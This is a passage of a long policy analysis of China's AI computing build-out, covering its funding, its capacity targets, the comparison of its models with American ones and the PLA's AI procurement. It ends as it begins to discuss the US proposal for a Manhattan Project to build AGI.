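Two trillion yuan over five years is about $59 billion a year. Bloomberg put the AI spending plans of leading American companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, at $725 billion for 2026. That is twelve times the Chinese plan's yearly average and almost two and a half times its five-year total.

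This comparison sets a state programme against private companies. Bloomberg's sources said that the 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. ByteDance, which created TikTok, was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion on AI, more than the state plan's average annual spending. The planning commission's 4 trillion yuan is a fairer figure because it includes companies' spending. It comes to about $118 billion a year, or a sixth of what the American companies planned for 2026.

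Money also buys more in China. Bloomberg lists cheaper labour, components and construction, and local government incentives. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in DigiChina's forum that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese-made processors. But even if a yuan bought twice as much in China as its equivalent does in the United States, the 4 trillion yuan would match only a third of the American sum. Cheap labour also does little to reduce the price of chips, which make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, and China needs more chips because its own are slower.

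### What 9,800 EFLOPS means

The industry ministry's plan also sets a physical target, which is easier to check than a sum of money. China's computing capacity for AI is to grow from 1,590 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) at the end of 2025 to 9,800 by 2030.

An EFLOPS figure means little unless the precision of the calculations is known. Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 binary digits (bits), and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact. A typical AI chip does about twice as many calculations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In September 2026 Huawei presented a cluster of 15,488 chips that scales to 120 EFLOPS (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Eighty-two such clusters would meet the national target by Huawei's measure but not by the ministry's, because Huawei's figure works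 out at nearly 8 quadrillion calculations a second for each chip, which the chip could reach only at very low precision.

The ministry's plan does not state the precision of its capacity figures, but it is almost certainly 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) put the country's 16-bit capacity at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. The ministry reported a capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). That matches Tao's 16-bit figure, since 788 increased by 177% is almost exactly 2,185.

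Growing from 2,185 to 9,800 EFLOPS in four and a half years requires an increase of about 40% a year, or 44% a year if measured from the ministry's starting point at the end of 2025. Both rates are much lower than the previous year's 177%. Capacity rose by 37% in the first half of 2026, and if it kept growing by 37% every six months, China would reach the 2030 target in late 2028. Jeremy Wallace, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, told DigiChina that Chinese clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver", and the computing target may be similarly cautious.

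The target looks harder in absolute terms. China added 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 1,200, and it needs to add nearly 1,700 a year until 2030. That requires more chips or faster ones, and Chinese factories are already struggling to meet demand.

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is a common unit for comparing countries' computing capacity. One H100 does roughly one quadrillion 16-bit calculations a second, so China's capacity in June 2026 equalled about 2.2 million H100s, and the target equals about 10 million.

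Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with the capacity of 81,000 H100s cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the capacity China wants to add between 2025 and 2030 would cost about $660 billion, or 4.5 trillion yuan. The real cost should be lower because chips keep getting cheaper for the same amount of computing. The projected 4 trillion yuan is therefore about what the target requires, but the 2 trillion yuan in Bloomberg's report would probably not be enough without the private companies' spending.

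### Electricity

American technology companies often have to wait for power, which is less of a problem in China. Yew and Wen argue that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap with the United States in AI (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Wallace notes that China added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025.

The Horinger site needs about 170 megawatts for its computers. If all 9,800 EFLOPS used power at the same rate, and cooling and other equipment added a fifth, Chinese AI data centres would draw about 25 gigawatts. Running continuously, they would use about 220 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2% of the 10 trillion that China consumes now. They would still need power lines in the right places, so planners want data centres close to wind and solar farms in the north and west. Electricity can make inefficient chips affordable to run, but it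 cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

### Who would pay

Bloomberg's sources said the 2 trillion yuan would come mainly from government debt, including bonds that run for more than ten years, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. If the long-term bonds alone funded the data centres, they would have to provide 400 billion yuan a year, half of the 800 billion yuan in such bonds planned for 2026. The data centres would compete for that money with railways, water projects and farmland, which is one reason to doubt that the state will spend the full sum.

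The planning commission, by contrast, says that companies will do most of the investing. Both accounts can be true, because the commission's figure covers a wider set of projects and its term for companies includes state-owned ones. When China Mobile borrows from a state bank to build a data centre, officials can describe the spending as company investment, although the state owns both the borrower and the lender.

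Banks are already lending more to technology firms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. These loans are for every kind of technology, so they do not measure AI spending.

Local governments add smaller amounts. Hohhot, the city nearest to Huawei's Horinger site, sets aside 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year for computing and AI, Lian (2026) reports. This includes 50 million yuan of vouchers that cover part of a customer's bill for renting computing power. The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan guidance fund. The yearly spending is tiny compared with the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Huawei's site has cost, but the vouchers address the separate problem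 of finding customers for the machines.

### The 80% rule

According to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would have to provide at least 80% of the technology in the new network, including AI chips. The industry ministry's plan sets no such percentage and calls only for more work to adapt data centres to Chinese chips.

In 2025 the government had set a stricter rule, telling new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Reuters (2026). Both rules could apply at once if the remaining 20% consists of memory, network equipment and other parts.

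A percentage rule also limits how quickly the programme can spend its money. If Chinese suppliers can deliver only 80 billion yuan of equipment in a year, the programme can buy at most 20 billion from abroad, so total purchases cannot exceed 100 billion even if the budget is 400 billion. The rest has to be left unspent until later or used for buildings and power lines. Epoch AI expects supply to stay tight. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

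The rule guarantees demand for Chinese chipmakers. The finance ministry has also proposed that, in ordinary government purchasing, officials reduce Chinese bids by 20% before comparing them with foreign ones. A Chinese supplier could then win while charging up to 125 yuan for something a foreign company offers at 100. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the government had finished the five-year plan. Sun thinks it did so because public-sector customers had come to expect it.

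### Stated reasons

Chinese officials justify the computing network mainly as a way to support the economy. It belongs to a programme called the "six networks", along with water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. The Communist Party's Politburo called for the programme on 28 April 2026. On 31 July, Premier Li Qiang's cabinet discussed it as one of several measures to increase domestic demand, according to Xinhua's *扎实推进“六张网”规划建设* (2026).

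A Chinese newspaper feature on the programme, *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展“压舱石”* (2026), says that every 100 million yuan of investment creates almost 600 jobs. At that rate, 4 trillion yuan for computing would create nearly 24 million jobs. That is hardly believable for data centres, because a lot of the money buys chips and a finished centre needs few staff. The average must come mostly from projects such as canals and pipes. Computing probably creates among the fewest jobs per yuan of the six networks, so the planners must want it for other reasons as well.

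One of those reasons is security, though officials use the word broadly. Jiang listed security last among the programme's purposes, after investment, demand, growth, efficiency and living standards. The industry ministry calls its sector "a strategic frontier" of international competition and wants China to control its own technology supply. One of the ministry's six groups of tasks covers network and data security, but most of it deals with hacking, leaks of personal data and telephone fraud.

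The plans for computing hardly mention the armed forces. The ministry's twenty-page plan has one phrase about them, on making military and civilian technical standards more compatible. In the five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, the chapter on computing comes under "Digital China", beside chapters on using digital technology and regulating it. In the 2017 AI plan, by comparison, the government openly called for stronger national defence.

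This change is weak evidence about what the government intends. Foreign governments have used Chinese statements about military-civil fusion to justify sanctions, so Chinese officials have good reason to omit them. The PLA could also rent or take over civilian data centres in a crisis, even if no telecoms plan mentions it. Still, almost nothing in the published documents supports describing the 4 trillion yuan as a military programme.

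### How foreigners read the plan

American specialists disagree about how much of the plan is a response to the United States. Triolo finds it "sharper" and more focused on security than the previous plan, which predates the 2022 export controls. Kendra Schaefer sees the plan as a response to scarce chips, but believes a better-coordinated network would benefit China whatever happens to the controls.

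Chorzempa points to the military language in China's five-year plan, such as "storm heavily fortified positions", but also finds the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In that plan, American officials wrote that they wanted "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese officials have at least as much reason to be alarmed by that wording as Americans have to be alarmed by the Chinese plan. Such mutual alarm is enough to create the security dilemma Jervis described, although official slogans are a poor guide to what either government will buy.

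Other analysts in Washington see the build-out as a sign of China's weakness. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. It supported keeping the export controls, and warned that sales of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, because Beijing itself limited imports.

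Both sides of that debate lack basic data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who buys chips, and expresses hope that Washington has a reliable secret estimate. American officials have meanwhile focused on access to chips, most recently with the November limits on renting them abroad.

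In *More than Meets the AI*, a paper from an Estonian defence institute, Hanso (2025) treats an earlier stage of the network as a matter of national security. That stage, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", sends work from China's crowded coast to data centres inland. Hanso takes from two American writers the argument that computing power affects security and long-term economic strength. Tao, at the German consultancy Sinolytics, pays more attention to the American lead, which she puts at about fivefold for AI computing as a whole.

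### Idle data centres and scarce chips

Chinese leaders worry that some of the money will be wasted. In the summer of 2025 Xi Jinping warned local governments against investing too much in AI, and an official of the planning commission promised to prevent a "follow-the-crowd" approach, according to Fortune. A year later Jiang told local governments not to rush into building computing centres all at once.

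Local officials had reasons to overbuild. Schaefer writes that they rushed to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether the local grid could power them or whether anyone wanted the computing. An official could report a new centre as soon as it opened, while the lack of customers became obvious only later.

Figures on how much of this capacity is idle are poor. A state-backed institute puts China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to Chinese state companies and agencies tending to run their own servers. This suggests that the rate mostly reflects how many organisations use shared data centres, although people often read it as the share of time that machines are working.

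A more direct figure comes from Zhengzhou, which has one of the network's main centres. *织就算力一张网* (2026) cites Cao Zhiguang, a manager at Sugon, as saying that use of the connected machines rose from under 50% to full load after the company began sharing work among sites. Sugon sells this kind of service, so it has an interest in reporting success. For Horinger, Epoch AI uses the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district, which is 76%.

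At the same time, Shilov reports that chips are so scarce in China that Huawei has postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips. Idle centres and a shortage can coexist because customers want large groups of new chips, while much of the spare capacity is in small centres with older or mixed equipment. Ten centres with 1,000 idle chips each cannot easily replace one centre with 10,000, because chips that train a model exchange data constantly and links between cities are far slower than the cables inside a building.

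A network can help more with everyday computing jobs. If a hospital in Shanghai wants software to check a thousand scans overnight, the chips don't need to be nearby, so a scheduling program can send the job to an inland centre with spare machines. If sharing raised average use of the chips from 50% to 75%, China would get 50% more computing from those it already has. The government wants to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028 under its plan *算力互联互通行动计划*.

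Growing demand may also put many of the idle machines to use before then. In March 2026 Chinese AI services processed 140 trillion tokens a day, more than a thousand times as many as two years earlier. New centres are also larger. By the end of July the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips was in use, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026).

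### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite pictures of Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, give a rare independent view of how quickly such a project grows. Workers cleared the land in October 2023. The first building was running twenty months later, in June 2025, with computing capacity equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. A second building brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third brought it to 81,000 in August.

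The campus still has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Colossus 2 must therefore have the capacity of more than a million H100s. If the ministry's figures are right, this one site has about half as much AI computing capacity as all of China had in June.

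Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. It bases its estimates on the size of the cooling equipment, company statements and assumptions about which chips are inside, so they could be far off. But Horinger would match Colossus 2 only if its true capacity were fourteen times the estimate.

Comparing single sites can exaggerate the gap between two countries, since a company can spread its chips over many smaller sites. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, a ratio of 4.7 to 1, compared with about 14 to 1 for the two sites. Tao also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in the most powerful clusters could be tenfold.

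### Why the model gap is so much smaller

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these ratios suggest. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

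China's computing gap looks larger than its model gap partly because analysts express the first as a ratio and the second in months. China's capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. At that rate, it would take about eighteen months to grow 4.7-fold, which puts China's computing roughly a year and a half behind. That is still much longer than the model gap of three or four months, and the remaining difference needs another explanation.

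A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much goes into its best model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. If an American company trains its best model on a tenth of its 500,000 chips and a Chinese company uses half of its 100,000, both models get 50,000 chips. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind in Raschka's comparison, so it trailed Kimi even though Amazon has far more computing power than Kimi's developer. Evidently, it also matters how well a company uses its chips and whether it publishes its best work.

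Companies that follow also spend less than those that lead, because once they know a method works, they can skip the failed experiments that came before it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Lambert (2026), in *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026*, thinks distillation helps Chinese developers do well on standard tests, which they focus on slightly more than American companies do. He was surprised that closed developers' greater computing power had not widened their lead.

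Public tests may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests from the spring of 2026, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Lambert likewise considers closed models more reliable in unfamiliar situations than open models with similar scores. Private tests are probably the better guide for an army, which has to expect an enemy to create unfamiliar situations on purpose.

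Chinese developers also use chips that the national total leaves out. Foreign cloud services gave them access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026, and could provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure would increase China's own capacity by almost half, but it is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. The 2027 forecast may be too high because of the American restrictions of November 2026.

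If those restrictions work, Chinese developers will depend more on Chinese chips for training. Some have already tried them. The delivery company Meituan says it used 50,000 Chinese chips to train a model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that most developers will still prefer Western chips where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation.

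The computing gap matters more once a model is finished. If two countries have equally good models for searching satellite pictures, the one with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies and search five times as many pictures in an hour. How much this helps an army depends on how many copies it needs. A headquarters that wants a summary of the day's reports can manage with a few dozen chips, and China has plenty. Running thousands of AI agents around the clock to look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks would take far more chips, and the army would compete for them with the companies that already cannot buy enough.

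## What the Chinese military buys

China's published computing plans hardly mention the armed forces, but PLA units and state-owned arms companies publish tens of thousands of procurement notices a year, some of them for AI. Foreign researchers use these notices to estimate how much of China's AI effort reaches its military. For 2023 and 2024, they found AI contracts with known prices worth about $270 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of the yearly investment in computing that Chinese planners expect until 2030. However, the PLA also buys in secret, and it can use some of China's best AI models without paying for their development.

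### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation as three overlapping phases, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Mechanisation gives the forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through networks and sensors. The third phase, "intelligentization", adds AI and other advanced technology. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to complete basic mechanisation by 2020 and to speed up intelligentization. The PLA is therefore adding AI while still improving the networks that supply it with data. For example, a program that recommends which ship to attack is of little use if the radar data doesn't reach it.

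Chinese writers have been vague about the third phase. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an older analysis from the American think tank CSBA, found that the PLA had not adopted a definition or a formal plan, though its theorists hoped for "leapfrog development" past their rivals. The Pentagon judges that China is still working out the concept, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

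The PLA wants AI to help it wage "system destruction" warfare, its theory of how to paralyse an enemy by striking the parts on which everything else depends, such as command centres, sensors and communications. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the PLA might try to cut the links between American ships, aircraft and satellites instead of sinking every ship. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI is meant to find such weak points by quickly sorting huge amounts of data.

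### What PLA units asked for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations, and leaves most requests for robots and vehicles to later studies.

Many PLA units wanted better surveillance, especially at sea. They asked for software that combines data from satellites, drones and sonar to find ships and submarines. To help commanders make decisions, they wanted programs that predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and others that suggest military objectives or ways to allocate resources. One unit sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, at distances over 200 miles. Another wanted software for making deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings of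 people), with source material in at least ten languages.

The cyber requests covered both defence and attack. One unit wanted AI to test the strength of several encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect the PLA hopes to read old messages it has intercepted. One of the more ordinary requests was for a security system that would include over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

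These requests also show what the PLA lacks. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the American think tank CSIS, calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles heel" of the Chinese navy. Several of the PLA's undersea requests were for data on normal ocean noise, temperature and salinity. Software needs such data before it can pick out the sound of a submarine, so the PLA was apparently still gathering the data needed for some of the systems it wanted.

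Most requests had fairly small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes and the PLA did not expect all of them to succeed. The researchers could not tell how well the finished systems worked or whether any unit adopted them. Their study is hard for outsiders to check because the requests are no longer online and it does not cite them individually.

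### AI's share of purchases in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. About 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November of that year, a smaller group than the 66,000 records, concerned AI or autonomy. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment, roughly as much as the US military.

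A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The Chinese government had reported that equipment took about 41% of its defence spending, which would be around $75 billion of the 2020 budget. If 1.9% of that went to AI, the PLA spent about $1.4 billion on it.

However, the number of contracts is a poor guide to how much the PLA spent, because an order for missiles and an order for translation software each count as one. If the average AI contract was worth half as much as the average PLA contract, AI's share of spending would have been just under 1%. Secret purchases could raise that share, but nobody outside China knows by how much.

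The $1.6 billion was for equipment, which CSET's estimate of Chinese research spending in 2018 had left out. Together the two studies suggested that the PLA spent at most a few billion dollars a year on AI, unless much of the spending was secret.

### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024

Under military-civil fusion, the Chinese government wants private companies and civilian universities to compete with the state-owned companies that have long supplied the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked for evidence of such competition in 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They identified these awards by searching for keywords, asking a language model to classify each notice, and checking the cases where the two methods disagreed. Their broad definition of AI included drones, virtual-reality equipment and data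 collection, but not medical systems.

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 listed a price, and those contracts totaled $535.5 million. If the others were worth as much on average, the total would be about $730 million, or $370 million a year. That is less than a quarter of CSET's minimum estimate of $1.6 billion for 2020. Any estimate above $1 billion a year therefore depends mostly on purchases that foreign researchers cannot see.

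At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. They called companies that do not report being state-owned "nontraditional vendors".

| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total of known prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
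| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. Most of the money still went to the PLA's old suppliers. State-owned companies won 63% of it, with a quarter of the contracts. The leading state company, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts. Nearly half of the research contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that have long worked for the military.

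Some newer companies are also close to the state. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA's Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete military system. But its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts of any nontraditional vendor, belonged until 2021 to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build China's surveillance systems.

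Nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. These similar rates don't show that competition is fair, because each notice names only the three best bids, so a start-up that came fourth in every contest would not appear in the data.

The data probably also exaggerate private companies' share of the PLA's total AI purchases. The PLA publishes requests partly to find new suppliers, but it has usually bought major weapons from state companies without open competition. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the contracts they studied are representative.

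It is even less clear whether military-civil fusion led the newer companies to sell to the PLA. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, which fits with Xi making military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. But China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly then, and many of these companies might have started anyway and later found that the PLA would buy their products. McFaul and colleagues leave the question open. A better test would compare these firms with similar ones that never sold to the PLA. If both groups mostly started in the same years, the policy would explain little.

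Between May and December 2024, the PLA published 1,249 AI-related awards, 20% more than in the same months of 2023. Their known value rose by 12.5% to $183.2 million. These published purchases grew faster than China's defence budget, which rose by about 7% in 2024, but from a very small base.

### DeepSeek models and American chips

In early 2025 DeepSeek released a leading AI model that anyone could download, and the PLA soon began asking for it. In March a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training range that used DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August another unit requested a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. The PLA also requested a system to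 command groups of unmanned vehicles. Dozens of procurement documents from the six months to October named DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the PLA had also explored using DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks to write software and run AI agents. They added that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of the developer Zhipu several times, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees did not know what was discussed. They want to keep Chinese models out of US federal contract work and critical infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress the military links.

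Baptista (2026) reported that Chinese military researchers had also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence.

Many PLA requests require suppliers to use Chinese technology, but McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American chips. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bans from export to China. The laboratory wanted them to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on how objects appear to radar-like and infrared sensors. Some military researchers evidently wanted American chips, although Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. He may be right about weapons and secret networks.

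McFaul and Bresnick conclude that selling China more advanced chips would probably help the PLA, both directly and through the models that Chinese companies train on them. The direct effect may be small and is hard to prevent, because sixteen H100s are a tiny part of China's computing capacity and a smuggler could carry them in a few boxes. The effect through civilian models is probably larger, because the PLA uses models that it could not easily have developed itself. But export controls reduce that benefit only if they slow Chinese developers, whose best models are still close behind the American ones.

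The PLA's published requests are mostly for small systems that need few chips, although Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's ambitions in military AI.

### Obstacles inside the PLA

Chinese military writers also worry about problems that more chips would not solve: a lack of good data, testing, whether officers can trust AI systems, and a shortage of trained staff.

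The PLA has little combat data because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Simulations can provide some of the missing data. One company won a $222,111 contract for a virtual training system for drones. But a program that learns from simulated battles can pick up its designers' mistakes about how an enemy would behave.

Testing military AI is difficult because a program that recognises ships in clear photographs may fail in fog, or when the enemy uses decoys. The PLA is paying for work on this problem. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones, and Beijing Jiaotong University is to build tools for measuring how uncertain an AI system's decisions are.

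Trust is a particular problem for the PLA because its leaders also doubt their officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who needs software to understand a battle may not notice when the software is wrong. PLA units also have a political commissar who shares command with the military commander. Jones and colleagues expect this to slow wartime decisions, and a computer's quick recommendation would not help much if two people then had to agree on it.

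Bresnick, writing for the think tank CEPA, doubts that the PLA has enough technically skilled people to build world-class AI systems. Many of the PLA's requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some companies that could help.

Lee reports in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that in 2023 most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this judgement may be out of date for software, but the PLA's command structure and training will take longer to change.

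### The purges

Since 2023 the Communist Party has removed many senior officers in a campaign against corruption. It overhauled the Rocket Force that year, and the purges have since reached the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military described widespread removals of generals and admirals, including some removals that had not been public, according to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025).

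Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to be less effective in combat because it has lost so many commanders. They cannot tell whether the party is choosing the new commanders for their ability or their loyalty.

Corruption can also damage AI systems directly. Jones and colleagues list fabricated maintenance records and falsified training certificates among the PLA's likely problems. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that one of the PLA's main uses for AI was predictive maintenance, in which software learns from past records when a part is likely to fail. If mechanics recorded repairs they never made, the software would learn that neglected engines last as long as repaired ones.

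The purges may eventually help the PLA. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Rocket Force overhaul could mean China was prioritizing internal reform and "more sustainable, effective long-term growth". Jones and colleagues studied the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts concentrated on its strengths, but they agree that China has improved its forces in nearly every area.

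### The Pentagon's assessment

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of Defense's latest annual assessment, mostly covers 2024. It warns that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report also says that Chinese AI models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

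The Pentagon was less impressed by AI in Chinese weapons. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, Chinese companies displayed aircraft that could release swarms of drones and a model of a fighter meant to control drones flying beside it. Pentagon analysts called the advertised AI features either "aspirational" or "modest". The advertised unmanned systems generally still needed people to fly them remotely, program fixed targets in advance or guide them heavily in other ways. Jones and colleagues likewise expect the PLA to have trouble finding and hitting targets that it has not planned for. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA showed autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder, though the parade did not test how well they would fight.

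The Pentagon asks Congress for money to counter China, so it has an interest in presenting China as a serious threat. Its low opinion of Chinese military AI is more believable because it runs against that interest. But most of the Pentagon's evidence predates the PLA's rush to use DeepSeek, so it may underestimate what Chinese units can do with language models now.

The Pentagon also mistook an announced sum for money already spent. Its report describes Beijing as "providing $47.5 billion" for the third phase of the Big Fund in May 2024, but the fund's shareholders had only promised that capital and would pay it in stages.

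### Is civilian AI spending really military spending?

Some people in Washington argue that all Chinese AI spending should count as military because the PLA can use whatever civilian companies develop. The PLA's use of DeepSeek supports this view, as does China's preparation for war. *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the government is probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military use.

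Contract data can greatly understate how much the PLA gains from civilian companies. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model and lets anyone download it, and a PLA unit buys a $500,000 server to run it. The contract data would include only the $500,000, even though the unit can now use the model. It would still be misleading to count the $100 million as military spending, because the company would have trained the model for its civilian customers anyway and Taiwan's army could download it too.

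How quickly the PLA can adopt civilian AI depends on the task. A unit can start using a language model for translation or programming soon after its release, and the Anhui request came about two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. Detecting submarines or coordinating drones in combat takes much longer because the PLA needs special data, equipment, tests and training that civilian companies do not supply. The view that civilian spending is military spending is therefore more convincing for office work and cyber operations than for weapons.

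The size of the PLA's secret AI purchases is unknown. If its total AI purchases were ten times what the public contracts suggest, they would be about $3.7 billion a year, or about 1% of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in 2025 and about 3% of the yearly investment in computing that planners expect. Even then, AI would be a small part of China's military build-up. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a Washington consultancy's December 2026 estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Most of that money must be going to ships, aircraft, missiles and other conventional equipment.

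## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AI

On 19 November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people. It compared the programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission argued mainly that the United States had to build AGI before China did, but it gave no evidence that the Chinese government was running such a programme. Congress did not take up the idea. The Trump administration later used the same comparison for a much smaller science programme, and in the autumn of 2026 it agreed to a dialogue on AI with Beijing.

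### The recommendation

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. All 12 commissioners approved it. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American security.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and said these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second, so a government funding this race would not know which one marked its end.

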